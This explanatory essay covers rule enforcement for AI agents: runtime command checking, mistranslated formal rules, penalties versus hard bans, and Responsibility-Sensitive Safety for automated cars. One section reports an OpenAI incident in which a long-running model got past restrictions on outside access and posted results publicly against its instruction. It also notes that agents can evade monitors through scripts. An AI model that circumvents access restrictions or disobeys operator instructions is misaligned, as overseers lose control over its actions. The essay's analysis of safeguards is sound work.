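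A rule applied to one command at a time can miss harm that depends on earlier commands. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates how the camera moved and uses that estimate to find moving objects, but skips the required check of the estimate. Each command looks correct on its own, but if the estimate is wrong, the car may treat a pedestrian as part of the background.

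VIGIL keeps a record of all the agent's commands, inputs and outputs. The rule in this case is that whenever the agent uses something that needs checking, the record must contain an earlier check of it. For each new command, VIGIL turns the record and the rule into logical formulas and tests whether they are consistent. If they aren't, it blocks the command and identifies what went wrong. The record is finite, so this resembles checking a finished plan.

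In 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would probably be lower in ordinary use if violations were rarer there. Li and colleagues also examined 216 runs of published agent tools and confirmed violations in 34 of them.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that applies rules about the order of actions while the language model is still generating its next command. The paper reports that agents followed the formal rules in 100% of its tests, with modest overhead.

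Unlike a shield, a check on past commands doesn't keep the agent out of dead ends. The check would let the softbot fill the tape with `notes` and then block it from deleting `film`.

### Errors in translating rules

Most users write rules in ordinary language, so someone or something has to translate them into formal rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a language model doing this may omit a clause, add a rule the user didn't ask for, or misstate a condition. Even perfect enforcement of the translated rules can't correct such mistakes.

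Wang and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. The rules caught 87.26% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. The results for the household robot are unclear. The paper reports that the rules caught 95.56% of risky cases, but it also labels that figure *precision*, which normally means the share of alarms that are correct. It gives 70.96% as the *recall*, which normally means the share of risky cases caught. The rules may therefore have missed about 4% or about 29% of risky cases.

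The individual mistakes are easier to interpret:

- A rule about sensitive files covered only the files and folders named in the examples.
- A rule against heating unsuitable objects didn't recognise that a kettle full of wine was dangerous.
- A rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant.
- A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

All these rules are valid in form. A program can check that each requirement has a matching formal rule, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends, but the speed limit would pass that check. Zhang, Qu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which the older model GPT-4o translated descriptions into formal planning problems. A planner could solve 94.4% of these problems, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning.

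Translating instructions into temporal logic can also take less computation. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces text generation with a classifier that answers a fixed set of questions about the instruction. On three benchmarks, the method was at least as accurate as the best language models that run locally, and it used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. Someone must still check that the resulting formula means what the user intended.

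### A written instruction that an agent broke

An agent can also break a rule that needs no translation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI had it compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and instructed it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then followed the contest's instructions and posted its results on GitHub.

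OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

The two instructions conflicted, and the report doesn't establish why the model followed the contest's instruction, though OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs and that training them to remember helped. In Weld and Etzioni's planner, a constraint excludes every plan that breaks it. But an instruction to a language model is only part of the text that influences its next action, so the model can still choose an action the instruction forbids.

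A separate program could have checked the destination of each post without relying on the model's memory. But it would work only if every relevant action passed through it, and the model in this case found a way around the restrictions. Li and colleagues likewise assume that every relevant action passes through VIGIL, which can't detect what happens inside a script that the agent runs as a single command.

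After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

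## When a fixed rule is enough

Suppose the tape drive is broken, and the softbot can free disk space only by deleting `paper.tex`. Weld and Etzioni's rule makes it refuse, whatever the file is worth. If free space is worth 10 points, an agent that weighs everything also refuses whenever the file is worth more than 10. The user therefore only has to know that the file is worth more than 10 points, not exactly how much.

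### A rule as a very large penalty

When every plan has a certain outcome and the number of outcomes is finite, a designer can replace any hard constraint with a penalty. Let *U*₀ be the value of the best plan that keeps the rule, and *U*₁ the value of the best plan that breaks it, both before counting the harm. With a penalty *M* for breaking the rule, a planner that looks for the highest total keeps the rule exactly when:

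*U*₀ > *U*₁ − *M*, which means *M* > *U*₁ − *U*₀

If the penalty for breaking a rule is large enough, the planner chooses the best plan that follows the rule, as it would with a hard constraint. In the disk example, no plan is worth more than 10, and doing nothing follows the rule and is worth 0. Any penalty above 10 therefore has the same effect as an absolute ban.

A fixed rule leads to the same choice as a full weighing if every plan that breaks the rule does more harm than it gains over *U*₀. If the tape drive works and making a copy lowers a plan's value by 2 points, the softbot can free the space safely for a net value of 8. Deleting the file without a copy gains only 2 points more, so the ban on doing so is right for every file worth more than 2. With the drive broken, the ban was right only for files worth more than 10. Better safe alternatives can therefore make a crude rule more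 accurate.

The equivalence holds only if the planner looks for the best plan that the rule permits, instead of settling for one that is good enough. The rule and the penalty also differ when every plan breaks the rule, because the rule then leaves the planner with no plan, while the penalty lets it choose the least bad one. Dont-disturb constraints never cause this problem in a static world.

The equivalence no longer holds when outcomes are uncertain. With a penalty of 11, the planner will accept a plan that gains 10 points even if it has a 90% chance of losing the file, because 10 − 0.9 × 11 is slightly above zero. For the planner to reject a one-in-a-million risk for the same gain, the penalty must exceed 10 million. If risks can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty matches an absolute ban.

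### What a mistaken rule costs

Suppose that in one order out of 50, the softbot can free the space only by deleting a file worth 2 points. The backup rule then blocks a net gain of 8 points, so the average loss is 8/50 = 0.16 points per order. If a point is worth a minute of the user's time, that is about ten seconds. An agent that weighs everything has to find out what each file is worth, and asking the user one question could easily take longer than that.

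Weighing also leads to mistakes. If, in one order out of 500, the agent mistakes a file worth 90 points for one worth 2 and deletes it to gain 10, it loses 80 points. That average loss is also 0.16 points per order, which cancels the rule's disadvantage even without counting time spent on questions or computation.

In general, the rule is the cheaper choice when:

*q* × *g* < *c* + *e*

*q* is the share of orders in which the rule blocks a worthwhile plan, and *g* is the average value lost when it does. On the right side, *c* is the cost per order of estimating and computing utilities, and *e* is the average loss per order from wrong estimates. If the rule also permits harm that weighing utilities would have prevented, the average loss from that harm belongs on the left side.

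Whether a fixed rule is enough depends on the stakes. If free space is worth 200 points instead of 10, the same rule blocks a gain of 198 points in one order out of 50, an average loss of almost 4 points per order, so asking the user is probably worthwhile. The user can easily correct a wrong refusal by changing the order, since the file is still there, but may not be able to undo a wrong deletion.

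The inequality leaves out the effort of writing the rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the equivalent cost for laws. In his terms, a rule's content is set before people act, as with a speed limit, while a standard's content is set afterwards, as with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule usually costs more to draft, because lawmakers have to gather the information in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because every driver and every court has to work out what is reasonable. Lawmakers draft a rule only once, so the extra drafting cost is worthwhile if the rule is used often.

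Suppose the softbot's designer spends ten hours writing and testing the backup rule, and weighing would use up 2 points per order. The rule saves 2 − 0.16 = 1.84 points each time, so it makes up for the 600 minutes after about 326 orders. A softbot with a thousand users might reach that number in a day, but a task that comes up once a year would take more than three centuries to reach it.

Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. The common objection that rules forbid harmless acts is partly an objection to short rules. Exemptions from the backup rule, such as one for preview images, lower *q* but take time to write.

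### Six conditions and how they fail

A fixed rule is likely to be both cheap and accurate if it meets six conditions. Each of them can fail:

1. The harm is visible in the effects of a single action. Suppose a softbot emails a list of employees' names and later a list of their salaries in the same order. Neither message reveals anyone's salary, but the two together reveal everyone's.
2. The list of harms is complete. A softbot with a rule against losing files may still publish them.
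3. A safe action is always available. If a robot's motor overheats while it is lifting a patient out of bed, both stopping and carrying on are dangerous.
4. The rules don't conflict. A company may have one rule that requires it to keep invoices for seven years and another that requires it to erase a customer's records on request.
5. The remaining risk is small. If one tape copy in 50 is unreadable, a softbot that archives and then deletes 1,000 files a year will lose about 20 of them while following the backup rule.
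6. Refusal costs little. On a hospital server, a full disk may stop the recording of patients' heart rates, and refusing to delete preview images could then cost a life.

Weighing everything would solve only some of these problems. It would give an answer when rules conflict and let the softbot delete the preview images on the hospital server. But a utility function that leaves out the harm of publishing a file treats that harm as zero, so it protects the user no better than the incomplete list. Any planner needs a record of the first email to detect that the second one reveals the salaries. The first condition also fails when an action that seems harmless leads into a trap, and a planner that weighs everything avoids the trap only if it looks far enough ahead.

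### A safe distance for automated cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that a car can check quickly. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. They proposed these rules even though driving seems poorly suited to fixed rules. An action that looks harmless now may lead to a crash several seconds later, other people's behaviour is uncertain, and a car that refuses to move is useless.

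They didn't try to guarantee that a car would never be in an accident. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. The aim is that the car should never cause an accident, and should make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, starting from five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
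- Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The last rule takes priority over ordinary traffic rules. Mobileye explains that a car may cross a lane marking to avoid an obstacle, as long as this doesn't cause a different collision.

Part of the case for RSS is the amount of driving needed to prove safety by road tests instead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at one per million hours, and wanted automated cars to reach one per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take at least a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles, and the tests would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

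For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance between them is:

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂)

If the result is negative, *d* is zero. The rear car has speed *v*₁ and the front car *v*₂. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ, when it may still be accelerating at up to *a*. The third term is its braking distance if it then brakes at *b*₁, the least braking the rule requires. The last term is the front car's braking distance at *b*₂, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect.

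Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is half a second, *a* is 3 m/s², *b*₁ is 5 m/s² and *b*₂ is 8 m/s². Then *d* = 15 + 0.4 + 99.2 − 56.3, or about 58 metres. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how many cars per hour could use a lane if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly *d* from the car ahead.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
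|---|---|---|
| As above | 58 m | 1,700 |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 70 m | 1,450 |
| The front car may stop instantly | 115 m | 900 |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 111 m | 930 |
| The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 21 m | 4,130 |

### How a proof replaces a search

When the distance first falls below *d*, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*₁ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops while the distance is still unsafe, it must stay there.

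To prove that the rear car never hits the front one, suppose the distance is safe now. If it stays safe, the cars never collide, because they must come too close before they can touch. If it becomes unsafe, the definition of *d* guarantees that a rear car that responds correctly from the first unsafe moment will either stop or regain a safe distance without a collision. Once the distance is safe again, the same argument applies to the next time it becomes unsafe. By induction, the rule prevents a collision for the whole journey, so the car never has to look beyond the next safe moment.

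Without such a proof, a planner might have to search through possible futures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car that chooses one of 10 sideways and one of 10 forward accelerations at each step. This gives 100 possible actions per step and 100ᵀ sequences over *T* steps, or 10²⁰ sequences for ten steps. Checking a billion sequences per second would take about 3,200 years. A table of every situation would also be too large. If six numbers describe each nearby car and each number has only ten possible values, five cars give 10³⁰ states.

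The safety check also treats each nearby car separately. The planner calculates the highest acceleration each one allows and obeys the lowest limit, so 20 cars need 20 short calculations. This works because the duties can't contradict each other. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time. The planner would then have to consider all the cars together, which would require much more computation and a different proof.

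RSS defines a second safe distance for sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only when both distances are unsafe, and the correct response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car has come too close from behind, it must brake. If two cars side by side have drifted towards each other, both must stop moving sideways.

The planner still weighs speed and comfort, but only among the actions that the rules allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce the search by having the planner choose between manoeuvres such as "overtake the car on the left" instead of exact accelerations. They report that it then has to inspect at most 10,000 trajectories at a time, however far ahead it plans.

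*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the basic argument with KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The paper proved that cars following the model don't collide in the forward direction, and that the model is optimal in that direction. The proof also covers the code generated from the model, but it applies to real cars only if the model's assumptions hold.

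### Other drivers, faulty sensors and excess caution

Suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly. The rear car has kept the required 58 metres, but it needed 115, so it crashes. Under RSS, the rear car isn't responsible, because it responded correctly and the front car slowed down more sharply than the model allows for. Mobileye's promise that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident" is therefore partly true by definition.

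Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *b*₂. They argue that every driver must make some assumptions about others, since a car prepared for the worst possible behaviour could hardly move. They want regulators to choose the values, which would make the assumptions public and the same for everyone. Regulators would then decide how much safety to give up for smoother traffic.

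RSS needs further assumptions when a car's view is blocked. A car may be following another at a safe distance but be unable to see a stopped vehicle ahead of them both. If the car in front swerves away at the last moment, the following car may have no time to stop. RSS lets the following car assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance, so neither of the two vehicles that collide is clearly responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions can happen, even with blocked views, if all road users follow the rules, but some of the people who share the road with automated cars don't.

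The distance calculation also needs correct measurements. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car can't be sure of obeying the first rule if its sensors miss the vehicle in front. Rain and snow lengthen braking distances. RSS allows different values for wet or icy roads, but the car has to recognise the road's condition to use them.

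Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address missed objects by requiring at least two independent systems to detect each one. They estimate that developers can test such systems with about 100,000 hours of recorded data instead of a billion. For example, if each of two systems fails in one hour out of 30,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But if 1% of the failures have a shared cause, such as heavy snow, this happens about once in three million hours, or roughly 300 times as often. The case for using less data therefore depends heavily on independence.

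A third objection is that the rules make cars too cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the safe distances as intentionally conservative. In the example above, another driver may well move into the 58-metre gap, and the automated car then has to fall back again. Leaving enough room for the front car to stop instantly would cut the lane's capacity by almost half, from 1,700 cars an hour to 900. This lost capacity corresponds to the worthwhile plans that the backup rule blocks.

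How cautious the rule is depends on the chosen values and on the car. An automated car can usually respond faster than a person and brake more effectively, so it can safely follow more closely. If its brakes are as good as the front car's, the distance in the example falls to 21 metres. However, the car may then have to brake at 8 m/s², which is uncomfortable for passengers and dangerous if the driver behind is following too closely.

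### Standards and recent studies

RSS has influenced technical standards, but those standards don't require its formula. Intel offered the model to the engineering organisation IEEE as a starting point for a standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. According to IEEE (2022), the resulting standard, IEEE 2846, gives a minimum list of assumptions and foreseeable situations that developers must consider in their safety models. In Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Intel's Jack Weast calls the standard technology neutral and "a minimum bar" on which governments can build.

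In April 2025, IEEE (2025) published a companion document, IEEE 3321, with guidance on applying the assumptions. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026) announced an amendment in May 2026 that adds situations and types of road user. These additions suggest that a list of reasonable assumptions is hard to complete, even for a single activity such as driving.

Researchers still use RSS, though not always as the final test of safety. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to cars that rely on outside computing services for some driving functions. *ScenePilot* calls RSS widely adopted, but derives a less cautious version from the physical limits of braking and steering. It uses this version to generate test situations in which the automated car fails to avoid a physically avoidable crash. The original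 RSS distances are unsuitable for this purpose because they would classify too many avoidable situations as unsafe.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check. To judge who is responsible for a simulated crash, it keeps one car's movements fixed, replaces the other driver with a reference model, and tests whether that model would have avoided the crash. Its main reference model is based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, and brakes gently or hard depending on the danger. The study uses this graded response rather than a sharp line between safe and unsafe because it is closer to how people brake.
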